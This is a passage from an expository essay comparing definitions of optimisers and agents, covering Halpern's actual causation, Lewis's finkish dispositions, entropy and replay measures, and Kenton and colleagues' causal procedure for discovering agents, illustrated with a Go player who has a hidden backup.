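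To imagine that an event is missing, Lewis departs from the actual course of events as late as possible. Without her last move, the player has therefore still made all her earlier moves, and they have still kept Shin out of the game. One could object that without her last move she would never have been playing, and so Shin would have won the game for her, but Lewis rejects this kind of backward reasoning.

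This solution works only if there is a moment when it is too late for the backup to help. With the machine that replaces bad moves before she can play them, there would be no such moment, and her choice of the last move would make no difference to the result. There would then be a chain only if the machine placing a stone counted as a different event from her placing the same stone. Lewis later proposed a fairly radical revision of his theory because of doubts about how it handled preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

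### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaces the chain with a rule about what we may hold fixed. He describes a situation using variables and equations that give each variable's value in terms of others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace its equation with the value we want and work out the values of the other variables.

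In his main example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. The equations are:

Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws

Billy's rock hits = Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit

The bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits or Billy's rock hits

If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the shattering doesn't depend on her throw. Halpern counts C as an actual cause of E if it meets three conditions:

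1. C and E both happen.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, if we hold them at their actual values and change C, E no longer happens. The set can be empty.
3. C includes nothing superfluous. (Otherwise, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of a forest fire.)

Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle even without it, whatever else we hold fixed.

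Imagining that Billy throws perfectly at an intact bottle and somehow doesn't hit it may seem odd. Halpern replies that we blame Suzy precisely because her rock hit and Billy's did not. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed us to change other variables, within limits, and so counted some things as causes that were not. For example, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. The earlier versions count the antidote as a cause of the target's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Under the 2015 version we have to leave the poison out, as the assassin did, so the antidote is not a cause.

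### The Go case in equations

Halpern's paper is about causation in general and doesn't discuss optimisers, so applying the definition to the Go player is an extension of his work. Neither Filan nor Soto suggests this repair in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*.

Let M be 1 if the player makes her moves and 0 if she has vanished. Let B be 1 if the backup steps in, and W be 1 if her side wins. To keep things simple, suppose that either player would be certain to win. Then:

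B = 1 − M

W = M or B

| | M | B | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual game | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She vanishes and Shin responds | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| She vanishes and we hold Shin at his actual inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B can change, W is 1 whatever M is. Once we hold B at 0, W equals M, so her playing is an actual cause of the win. Shin's presence is not a cause, because she wins without it.

The second equation has to refer to what Shin does. If we left out B and wrote that her side wins if she plays or Shin is in the room, her playing would no longer be a cause by itself. Shin is in fact in the room, and holding that fixed means her side wins whether or not she plays. The model needs a variable for whether Shin plays, just as the model of the rocks needs one for whether Billy's rock hits.

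The same method works with averages. If we hold Shin fixed at doing nothing, her side wins 70 games in 100 with her and none without her. Her score is 0.70, and it would be the same if a beginner or an equally strong player were waiting instead. Holding Shin fixed also differs from sending him home. In the case where she blunders badly in 10 games out of 100 and Shin rescues 5 of them, we hold him at playing in those 10 games because that is what he actually does. If he would win 98 per cent of games that he played from the start, her side would win about 10 games without her and 75 with her. Her score is then 0.65, which is reduced by her blunders but not by his presence in the other 90 games.

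### What freezing the backup does not settle

Holding the backup fixed answers the objection that an optimiser can fail the test, but not the objection that other things can pass it. The set of variables we hold fixed can be empty, so everything that makes an ordinary counterfactual difference is still an actual cause, and the repair can't exclude anything that already passed. Filan's liver is still a cause of his income, the cap is still a cause of the water's staying in the bottle, and the lead weight on the club's shelf is still a cause of the player's victory.

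Holding the backup fixed can even count new cases as causes. In an example that Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join again further on, so the train would have arrived anyway, and the flip is not a cause under the removal test. But if the model has a variable for whether the train travels on the left-hand track, we can hold that variable at "no". Without the flip, the train then takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip is a cause of its arrival. If the model has variables only for whether each track is blocked, the flip is not a cause, so the result depends on which variables the modeller chose.

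Some optimisers still fail, such as two neighbours who both water a plant every day when either one's water would be enough. Neither makes a difference, and neither is an idle backup whom we could hold at doing nothing. In a similar example from Halpern, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river where 50 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Neither company's dumping is a cause alone, but the two together are. Lewis declined to discuss symmetrical cases of this kind because he had no firm opinions about them. The neighbours are easier to judge, since both are surely trying to keep the plant alive and going about it sensibly. We could pass anything that is *part* of a cause, but then the bodyguard's needless antidote would also pass, because it and the assassin's change of heart are parts of the same cause.

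The games that the player loses also pose a problem. Suppose she loses narrowly, without blundering badly enough to bring Shin in. If she had not been there, Shin would almost certainly have won, so her playing is an actual cause of the defeat. That is a reasonable claim about causation, but a test for optimisers that relied on it would again give her credit for losing. The test would have to require holding Shin fixed, whereas Halpern's definition only permits it.

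We might then require everyone else's actions to stay as they actually were. This would rule out the lead weight, which makes no difference if the saboteur still does nothing. But it would also rule out a ship's captain who steers by giving orders, because the orders change nothing if the helmsman's hands have to move as they actually did.

Halpern's second version of the bodyguard story raises the question of who decides what to hold fixed. This time the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim dies without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival. Most people would disagree, since the bodyguard only neutralises a danger he brought about.

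This story has the same equations as the Go case. Let I be 1 if Shin stays idle, so that I = M and her side wins if M is 1 or I is 0. Likewise, there is poison if and only if there is an antidote, and the victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison. So crediting the player but not the bodyguard requires something that is not in the equations. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that causality involves more than structural equations, and proposed adding a theory of what is normal. We can then ignore the world where the assassin poisons the coffee although there is no antidote, because it contradicts the story and is much less normal than what happened.

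Appealing to normality may help us credit the Go player, since spectators at a Go club usually sit still even when a player leaves. But it would be very abnormal for a first officer to sit still after the captain vanished, so we would have to let him land the aircraft, and the captain would again get no credit for steering it.

### Dispositions that vanish when tested

The removal test goes wrong because carrying it out changes the situation. Philosophers who study dispositions call things that interfere in this way "finks". Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. He leaves it alone unless someone strikes it, in which case he instantly casts a spell that makes it tough. The glass is fragile, yet it would not break if struck. Conversely, the philosopher C. B. Martin's "electro-fink" makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it,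 so the obvious test for a live wire gives the wrong answer.

Another of Lewis's examples is even closer to the Go case. A glass has a property that makes it fragile. If someone struck it, it would lose that property and immediately gain a different one that also made it fragile. It would break, but not because of the property it has now. Similarly, the side would win without the player, but not because of anything she contributes.

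Lewis repairs the definition of a disposition by holding its basis fixed. On his definition, a glass is fragile if it has some property of its own such that, if the glass were struck and kept that property for long enough, the property and the blow would together cause it to break. The property must also include everything the glass itself contributes to the breaking, so that a tough glass doesn't count as fragile just because, when struck, it would gain another property it needs in order to break.

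Cases like Willie's show why the property has to belong to the thing itself. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but his very big brother hurts anyone who bothers him. Lewis says the disposition to hurt such people is the brother's, not Willie's. He also argues that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. So the sorcerer's glass must be fragile, because unprotected glasses from the same production line are. If steering works like this, we can test the Go player by putting an exact duplicate of her in a club without a master, which gives her a score of 0.70.

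The analogy also shows the problem with holding too much fixed. If we defined a fragile glass as one that would break if struck while all its own properties stayed the same, no glass would count as fragile, because a glass whose properties stayed the same could not bend, vibrate or crack. Likewise, if we removed the player and held everyone else in the room to their actual behaviour, her opponent would go on answering moves that nobody had made. We have to hold Shin fixed and leave the opponent free, and we must already understand the game to know which of them to hold fixed.

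It also matters whether the backup is inside or outside the system. Michael Smith defended the principle about responsibility by treating Frankfurt's hidden device as a fink, which leaves the agent's ability to do otherwise intact as long as nobody activates the device. Cohen and Handfield (2007), in *Finking Frankfurt*, argue that this defence works only for devices outside the agent. Their counterexample is Frankfurt's willing addict, who so regularly chooses to take a drug that she may not know her addiction would force her to take it. They argue that her addiction, which is part of her, removes her disposition to refrain instead of merely hiding it. They similarly deny that a glass is fragile if its own structure would make it harden when struck, whereas Lewis thinks such a glass can be disposed both to break and not to break.

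For optimisers, an internal backup usually doesn't interfere with the test. If a chess program has a routine that would replace any bad move, removing the program removes the routine too. But if we ask whether the program's main search is an optimiser, the routine is now outside the system being tested, and we have to hold it fixed. What an observer may hold fixed therefore depends on where they draw the system's boundary.

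*Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* challenges the practice of ignoring idle devices. It argues that a device that would help an agent to act if the need arose sometimes affects what the agent is capable of. If so, there is no principled reason to count such devices while ignoring the ones that would take over. Similarly, a robot's spare battery may never switch on, but most engineers would count it when judging how reliably the robot can do its job.

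Philosophers haven't settled how to define dispositions either. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* accepts that Lewis's definition deals with finks, but lists "masks" as another main type of counterexample to counterfactual analyses. A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition, as an antidote blocks the effect of a poison. *Minkish dispositions* argues that Lewis's more complicated definition also fails.

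### Breaking the match between a thermostat and its room

Halpern restricts his definition to models without feedback, where no variable can affect itself through others. A thermostat and the room it heats affect each other, so his method needs separate variables for the thermostat and the room at each moment. The other repair starts from this feedback. It compares a system that responds to its surroundings with the same system when its state no longer matches them, so it needs no absent system or "null action".

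Suppose a room can be hot, warm or cold and a thermostat can be on high, low or off. High makes the room one step warmer if possible, low keeps its temperature the same, and off lets it get one step colder if possible. At the same time, the thermostat switches to off if the room was hot, low if it was warm and high if it was cold. The table gives the next state of both for each of the nine combinations.

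| Room now | Thermostat on high | Thermostat on low | Thermostat off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | hot, off | hot, off | warm, off |
| Warm | hot, low | warm, low | cold, low |
| Cold | warm, high | cold, high | cold, high |

Now suppose the room is equally likely to be hot, warm or cold, and the thermostat has the appropriate setting (off, low or high, respectively). After one step the room is certain to be warm, but the thermostat is equally likely to have any of its settings, so there are three equally likely states. Their entropy, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are, is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

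To break the match, we keep the same chances for the room and the same chances for the thermostat, but pair them at random. All nine combinations are then equally likely. Two of them lead to a hot room with the thermostat off, two lead to a cold room with the thermostat on high, and the other five lead to five different states. The entropy of the result is about 2.7 bits. The strength of the optimisation is the difference:

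strength = entropy after random pairing − entropy after actual pairing = 2.7 − 1.6 = 1.1 bits

A smarter thermostat returns to low when its current setting is about to make the room warm. With the appropriate starting settings, it always ends up on low in a warm room, so the entropy is zero. After random pairing, the entropy is 2.2 bits, so the smarter thermostat's strength is 2.2 bits, about twice that of the simple one.

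The smarter device does no better than the simple thermostat at warming the room in that one step. With either device, the room is certain to be warm with the actual pairing and equally likely to be hot, warm or cold after random pairing, a difference of 1.6 bits. The whole advantage comes from the thermostat's own setting, which matters later because the simple thermostat may still be on high in a warm room and will then overheat it. It can cycle through six states forever, from too hot to too cold and back.

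The score depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Suppose all nine combinations are equally likely and we let the system run for one step before measuring. The simple thermostat then has a strength of zero, because its cycles never bring the possibilities together, while the smarter one has about 1.1 bits. The measure also doesn't depend on any goal. A device that reliably made the room cold would score just as well, and we would have to infer its goal from where the outcomes gathered.

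### Replaying the system's behaviour

A later version of the proposal doesn't use starting probabilities. It takes the actual course of events and slightly changes one variable in the system's surroundings, such as the temperature of the room at noon. It then compares what happens if the system responds to the change with what happens if the system repeats exactly what it did in the undisturbed world. If the system is steering, the effect of the change should shrink more when it responds.

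Let n be the variable we change and m a later variable that we measure. Let w, x and y be the values of m in the undisturbed world, the world where the system A responds, and the world where it replays. The definition is:

Comp(A; n, m) = limit of (x − w) ÷ (y − w) as the change to n shrinks to zero

Op(A; n, m) = −ln |Comp(A; n, m)|

Op uses the natural logarithm, so it is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is positive if the system's response reduces the effect of the change, zero if the response makes no difference, and negative if the response magnifies the effect.

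In a simple model, the thermostat reads how far the room is from 25 degrees, and at each step the room moves back by a fraction k of the last reading. Suppose the room starts at 35 degrees, k is 0.01, and we add a thousandth of a degree at the start. The room still ends up at 25 if the thermostat responds, but stays a thousandth of a degree too warm forever if it replays. After 1,000 steps, the response has reduced the disturbance to about a 25,000th of what it would have been, so Op is about 10 nats. Doubling k roughly doubles the score. Neither the size of the added disturbance nor a regular rise and fall in the temperature, however large, affects the result.

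Real heaters have limited power, so a thermostat in a very cold room runs the heater at full power and would do the same if the room were slightly warmer. Responding and replaying are then identical and Op is zero, even though the thermostat is working as intended. In a model with a target of 25 degrees, Op rises above zero only when the temperature enters the range from 24 to 26.

We can correct for this by adding up 1 − Comp over a range of starting temperatures. That quantity is close to 1 where the thermostat eliminates the disturbance and 0 where it has no effect, so the total is roughly the width of the range of temperatures from which the thermostat can reach its target in the time available. For a device that can change the temperature by 1 degree per unit of time, the total after 10 units is 19.96, close to the 20 degrees between 15 and 35. Halving the device's power halves the total,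 while halving the width of the band hardly changes it. This is a sensible measure of a thermostat's power, but someone has to choose the starting temperatures and a scale on which to add them up, a choice the measure was meant to avoid.

The replay measure also gives the right answer for the bottle cap. If we describe the cap by its shape and position, it does the same thing whether or not we disturb the water, so Op is zero. The liver is harder to exclude. Suppose its owner eats an unusual meal. If his liver responds to the meal, he goes to work as usual, but if it replays its behaviour from a day without that meal, he may be too ill to work. The liver therefore reduces the meal's effect on his income, which gives it a positive score.

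### Negative, complex and chaotic scores

The Lorenz system, a standard example in the study of chaos, has three variables, a, b and c, which affect one another. When its parameter ρ is 0.8, all three settle to zero from any starting point. If we treat a as the system and disturb b, the scores for later values of b and c are negative, although we might expect each part to get some credit for the settling.

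We can see why from the standard equations. Near zero, a disturbance to b fades by about 63 per cent per unit of time if a merely replays its behaviour. If a responds, the disturbance passes into a and back to b, and fades by only about 17 per cent. The whole system is therefore stable despite a's response. So the negative score seems right, though it means that a system can settle down reliably while the part we are examining gets no credit.

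If we disturb c instead, c is briefly above its undisturbed value in one comparison world and below it in the other. The ratio is then negative, and its logarithm is a complex number. The bars around Comp avoid this by ignoring the sign, but Op still becomes infinite whenever the disturbance passes through zero, so a thermostat that overshot could appear infinitely powerful for an instant.

When ρ is 28, the system is chaotic, so tiny disturbances grow very large. Op then fluctuates wildly and tends to become more and more negative. The fluctuations are much smaller if we count a as the system only up to time 10 and let it respond freely afterwards. In short simulations, disturbances of different sizes give the same score, so the measure seems to be well defined even here, but it is hard to see what anyone could learn from it about steering.

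A more basic objection is that the measure favours systems that keep things the same over systems that try to get as much of something as possible. Suppose an investor doubles her money every ten years, and we give her an extra pound at the start. If she responds, she invests it and has two extra pounds after ten years. If she replays her actual trades, the pound sits in her account. Comp is 2 and Op is −0.7, so her score falls as she gets better at using opportunities.

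### The replay test with a backup

Replay tests also have the problem with Shin, even though nobody leaves the room. Shin also steps in if the player's moves turn bad, and replayed moves soon do.

Suppose she is well ahead in a game she goes on to win, and we change one of her opponent's later moves. (Go moves can't vary continuously, so one different move stands in for the tiny disturbance.) If she responds, she still wins 90 per cent of the time, a drop of 0.10 from the actual win. If she replays her original moves, they no longer answer what her opponent is doing, and some may land on occupied points. Without Shin, she then always loses, a drop of 1. Comp is therefore 0.1, and Op is 2.3 nats.

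If Shin is watching during the replay, he sees the bad moves, takes over and wins 95 per cent of the time, so the loss is only 0.05. Comp is now 2 and Op is −0.7. As in the removal test, the player's score has changed from clearly positive to negative because of someone who did nothing in the actual game. Pairing her moves with positions on the board at random would have the same effect, since most of the moves would be bad enough to make him take over.

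We can restore the score of 2.3 nats by making Shin replay his actual behaviour too, which was to stand still. That combines the two repairs, and we again have to know to freeze Shin but not her opponent.

Lewis's account of control suggests a different kind of test. Lewis wrote in 1973 that someone controls an outcome only if the outcome depends on what she does and what she does depends on which outcome she wants. Shin breaks only the link between her moves and the result. If she had wanted to lose, she would still have chosen different moves, whoever was standing behind her.

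## Tests that change the goal or the consequences instead of the system's presence

The link between what the Go player wants and what she does suggests a way to find out what a system is steering towards without removing it or rearranging its parts. Some tests change the goal and measure how much work it would take to turn the system into one that pursues something else. Others change the consequences of the system's actions and check whether it would then act differently.

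### Turning a system to another goal

In 2021 a contributor to LessWrong proposed a definition based on changing the goal. Something is an optimiser if we can describe a concrete change to it that would produce a system that does unusually well at another goal. The description must be significantly shorter than a description of such a system from scratch, meaning without reference to any other system. This must also hold for a wide range of goals. For each new goal, we can calculate

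saving = length of the description from scratch − length of the change to S

and an optimiser is something that offers a large saving for many goals. The change has to be concrete because otherwise a rock would pass. "This rock, except that it is brilliant at chess" is a very short description.

A human passes this test easily, because we can describe a system that is very good at collecting stamps as a competent adult with a passion for stamps. A description from scratch would have to explain how to earn money, bid at auctions and spot forgeries. A toaster fails because its heating elements and spring don't help with collecting stamps.

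Chess programs are harder to classify. Suppose a program has 1,000 lines of code for looking ahead and 3,000 for the rules of chess and the value of different positions. A draughts program of the same design might need 1,000 lines for looking ahead and 2,000 for draughts, so reusing the look-ahead code would save a third of the work. But if the chess program contains only chess advice and memorised openings, we save almost nothing. A commenter therefore objected that the definition captures general optimisers, not all optimisers. The proposer replied that a program with chess-specific rules may still contain a planning algorithm worth keeping, and that an optimiser for one goal only has to *help* in making an optimiser for another. This reply doesn't cover a program with no planning algorithm. The proposer accepted that there might be an optimisation algorithm that is useless for every other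 goal, but couldn't think how to build one.

The result also depends on which goals we try. Turning a thermostat's dial can make it keep a room at 15 degrees instead of 20. It therefore passes the test for a wide range of temperatures, but it fails for a goal such as collecting stamps.

An earlier version of the definition also required the system itself to do unusually well at some goal. The proposer dropped this because optimisers can be counterproductive. For example, someone may start a war to make the world better and make it much worse. The proposer also considered two more difficult cases:

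- **Entangled goals.** A system's goal might be so tightly bound up with its workings that nobody could change the goal without breaking the system. The suggested remedy was to count such a system if the shortest way to describe it is as the product of another optimiser that set out to make something of this kind. The proposer admitted that this seemed ad hoc.
- **A giant bundle of methods.** A huge system might contain a separate special-purpose method for every goal anyone can think of, and a switch for choosing between them. It would pass the test although none of its methods helps with any other goal. The proposer thought this hardly mattered, because such a system would be powerful and possibly dangerous anyway.

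The proposer then offered a simpler, informal definition: an optimiser is a system that can perform well at some goal "for a reason that generalizes". An explanation of why it succeeds should help us to build or understand systems that succeed at many other goals. This definition has an advantage over the first that the proposer didn't mention. Suppose someone engraves the code of a good planning program on the base of a toaster. We could then describe a stamp collector very briefly as a computer that runs the engraved program with stamps as its goal, so the toaster meets the first definition. It doesn't meet the second, because the engraving has nothing to do with why the toaster makes good toast.

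One suggestion for making the second definition exact was to explain the system to an agent not intelligent enough to have invented it, then ask the agent to build optimisers for other goals. But the result depends on how intelligent the agent is. A dull agent would fail whatever we explained, while a clever one that had been taught how a toaster works might be able to build a kettle and a hair dryer.

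The proposer doubted that the definition of an optimiser mattered much, because an alien drone that conquered planets by pure reflex would be just as dangerous as an optimiser, even though it would not be one under either version of the definition.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, change the consequences instead of the goal. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects. They prefer the word "agent" to "optimiser", but they offer the condition as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something or merely happens to influence it.

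For example, a rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Removing it would greatly change the flow of water, and nearly every rock of another size would block the pipe less well. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size, so it is not an agent. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

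Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

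We can interfere with this by changing an outcome, for instance by picking up the mouse after it has chosen and putting it on the left, so that it has no chance to adapt. We can also change a *mechanism*, the rule that determines an outcome, by altering p or q on every run so that the mouse can learn about the change. The mouse's policy is a mechanism too, since it determines which way the mouse goes. The table shows how a well-informed mouse would respond.

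| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

The distinction between outcomes and mechanisms explains why a thermostat can do well on the replay test but fail this one. The replay test changes the temperature of the room, which is an outcome, and the thermostat responds. If we instead change a mechanism, by making the heater cool the room, the thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, and so makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known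 about the change to the heater. Similarly, they count the training of a reinforcement learning program as an agent, but in general not the fixed policy that the training produces.

### How to discover a decision and its goal

The experimenter doesn't have to guess what the mouse wants. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that starts from a list of variables and their mechanisms and works out which variables are decisions and which are goals:

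1. Take any two items on the list. Hold all the others fixed, vary the first and see whether the second responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
2. Look at each arrow that runs from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V. Cut all the effects that W has on other variables. If V's mechanism still responds, W matters for its own sake and not for what it leads to.
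3. Now cut all the effects that V has on other variables. If V's mechanism stops responding, it was responding because of what V could bring about.
4. If an arrow meets the conditions in both steps 2 and 3, label V a decision and W its goal.

When we vary q, the mouse's policy changes. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut in step 2. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the cheese's position, as step 3 requires. Its choice is therefore a decision, and the cheese is its goal. The policy also responds to p, but only while the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese, so the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

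The paper proves that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, some of them demanding. One is that agents choose the best available policy after every change, which few real mice would do. Another is that only decisions have mechanisms that respond as described in steps 2 and 3, which excludes false positives by assumption. A later version of the abstract, in Kenton et al., *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, specifies that the procedure works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

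### Who decides what counts as a policy?

The AI researcher Ryan Carey made the most basic criticism in a comment on *Discovering Agents* (2022), zac_kenton's forum summary of the paper. To apply the definition to a physical system, we need to know which of its parts are policies. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions had objectively right answers, and thought the definition was better at showing why agents are hard to identify than at identifying them.

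Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that the distinction between outcomes and mechanisms arises naturally when a situation repeats. Whatever can change only between rounds, in response to earlier rounds, is a mechanism. He also thought that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, because humans who had evolved in a different world would have different reflexes. He wanted to distinguish reflexes from "proper agents", such as humans, which can adapt without evolving again.

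MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, show that the result can depend on which variables are labelled as mechanisms. Suppose the mouse sees where the cheese is on each run and goes there. We can describe the cheese's position as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism to which its policy adapts. The causal structure is the same, but the procedure finds an agent only under the second description. They also object that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer and is a theoretical method that people can't readily use. Matt MacDermott and Everitt, who both worked on this paper, had also worked on the original definition. The paper grants that the original definition may let us distinguish a system's true goal from one that merely happens to fit its behaviour so far, because it involves changing the situation.

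The result also depends on which variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a thermometer built from a blueprint. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision aimed at correct readings. If the model omits the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer itself a decision, because people would have built a slightly different one for a different scale.

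Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this point to adaptation. Consider a fixed policy that maps each situation to an action. The policy is adaptive if any change in the action counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation means giving a different action in the same situation. They conclude that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a set of prior choices, which they call arbitrary. That word seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the road is the right frame for enforcing a speed limit. They also suggest that we might choose a frame by how well it helps us to predict or explain.

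### Degrees, trivial goals and groups

One response to the yes-or-no problem is to measure adaptation. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because he wants green grass. If someone replaces the grass with a kind that needs less water, he may water it less. We can measure how quickly he adapts and how well his lawn does with and without the change. We can also count how many changes to his surroundings he can cope with, which indicates how robust he is, or how many changes to his goal, which measures his retargetability. This second count connects the two families of tests.

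Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, address a different problem. On their definition, a system is an agent for a goal if it responds rationally to that goal in every context, where a context is a setting of all the other mechanisms. In the standard case, this means that

the system's policy in context c maximises E[G], for every c

Everything meets this condition for a goal that gives all outcomes the same score, because every policy is then equally good. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts. This excludes the rock in the pipe, but not a wooden door that sticks in damp climates, because the door's behaviour changes with its surroundings. To exclude the door, we would also have to exclude goals that give all outcomes the same score.

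The same paper addresses where a system ends. Kenton and colleagues had discussed a learning program with two parts, an "actor" that picks the action with the highest rating and a "critic" that rates actions by predicting their reward. By the procedure's criteria, the actor aims at high ratings and the critic at accurate predictions. Neither aims at reward, yet the program as a whole seems to pursue it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a simpler model, with a single agent that maximises reward, faithfully summarises the detailed one.

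They also examine groups by changing what the members want. In a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, the citizens vote on how much their own country pollutes, and the researchers change how much individual citizens favour pollution. When the median vote decides, a model that treats each country as one agent predicts the new pollution levels with 89 per cent less error than a forecast of no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decides, the model's error is 9 per cent larger than the forecast's. Whether a group behaves much like a single agent can therefore depend on its voting rule.

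### The cap, the liver and the player

The bottle cap fails both kinds of test, as it should. No short change would turn it into a stamp collector, and if the neck of the bottle were wider, the cap would stay the same size and fall off. The cap passes only if we include its makers' response. If we model just the cap and the water, and assume that the factory would have made a wider cap for a wider neck, the cap counts as a decision aimed at keeping the water in, just as the thermometer did when we left out its blueprint.

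The liver passes the first version of the 2021 definition for the same bad reason as the engraved toaster. Nearly all its cells contain the genes for a whole human being, so in principle we could describe a stamp collector as a person grown from one of those cells and given a passion for stamps. That description is far shorter than one from scratch. The revised version gives a better result, because the genes for building a brain are not why the liver keeps its owner fit for work.

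The causal definition works well for the liver. If a man's employer started to pay people more for being ill, his liver would go on cleaning his blood as before, so it isn't an agent for his income. But evolution would have produced different livers if healthy ones had made our ancestors less likely to reproduce. On Everitt's view, if we include this process, the liver inherits agency from evolution, but for reproduction and not for income, which fits Filan's view of where livers come from.

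For the Go player, the simplest change of goal is to make her want her side to lose. If Shin is behind her, he will step in when she plays badly and her side will probably win, so she does poorly at her new goal. This has little effect on her overall result, because the test covers a wide range of goals and Shin can't stop her from achieving others, such as collecting stamps.

Suppose the club announces that the side with *less* territory wins. The player would start to give territory away, so the causal definition counts her as an agent whose goal is to win. Her removal score of −0.28 is irrelevant because this test depends on her policy, not on the result of the game. The test also gives a sensible answer about Soto's Alice, who presses a button that destroys paintings because she believes it creates them. If we could convince her of the truth, she would stop. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems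 Theory* (2025) makes this condition explicit by describing agents as systems that would adapt "if they were aware" of the different influence of their decisions.

A chess program is harder to inform than Alice. If we change the rules of chess without telling the program, it plays as before and fails the test. If we edit its file of rules, it plays differently, but it isn't clear whether we have informed the program or built a new one. The difference is obvious with a human being, because we can inform them by speaking.

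### Can a backup hide adaptation?

The player adapts to the new rules because she doesn't know about Shin. Suppose instead that she knows about Shin and cares only about her side winning, and that Shin is certain to secure the win whatever she does. All her policies are then equally good. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent with equally good policies always picks the same one, so she will not adapt to a change in the rules while Shin is there as a backup, even though she would without Shin.

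Their procedure can still uncover it, because it varies each mechanism under every setting of the others and draws an arrow if there is a response in any one setting. In one of those settings, Shin never steps in and the player knows this, so the player's policy responds to the rules. This avoids the main weakness of holding the backup fixed, which was that the experimenter had to decide in advance to freeze Shin and not the opponent. But the response shows only what the player would do if she were on her own, so an airline captain who sleeps through the landing and would wake only if the first officer left would also pass.

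A backup that acts on the policy is a more serious problem for the procedure. The paper includes a program whose choices a human can override before they take effect. The procedure still classifies the program as an agent, because its policy responds to changes in how outcomes are scored. But suppose, to add an example not in the paper, that someone has put a chip in the Go player's brain that would stop her from changing how she plays in response to new rules. The rules never change, so the chip never activates. She chooses each move because it helps her to win, yet she would not adapt if her moves had different consequences.

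This Frankfurt case seems to count as strongly against the causal definition as Filan's case does against the removal test. A bystander can also produce the opposite error. If a plumber stands ready to replace the rock in the pipe whenever the pipe changes width, the size of the rock in the pipe will adapt perfectly, though the rock does nothing.

The 2021 definition handles the chip better, since "take out the chip and make her want to lose" is still a short description. The causal procedure can handle it too, if the chip is a separate variable that the experimenter can switch off. But if we count the chip as part of the player, as Cohen and Handfield count the willing addict's addiction as part of the addict, the experimenter has no separate backup to switch off, and the player fails the test.

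## Accounts by robustness of the whole system

Every test so far picks out part of the world to remove, scramble, freeze or give a new goal. A hidden backup can cause problems for these tests whether it is inside or outside that part. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint treats everything as a single system. In the Go game, the system includes the player, her opponent, the board and anyone standing behind her chair. We then ask where the system tends to end up, and whether it still ends up there after we interfere with it.

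### Recovering from disturbances

Flint's term for a whole that behaves in this way is "optimising system". His definition has three parts:

1. There is a set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction. (A configuration is an arrangement of everything in the system.)
2. From anywhere in the basin, the system tends to move to one of a smaller set of target configurations.
3. It goes on moving towards the same targets if something disturbs it on the way.

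One of Flint's examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and an incentive to build. If nobody interferes, the contents of the chamber turn into a house. If someone pulls down a wall at night, the builders put up another the next day. But if someone scrambles all the atoms in the chamber, no builders are left to build the house. Every basin has an edge beyond which the system no longer recovers, and Flint describes a system that crosses it as dying.

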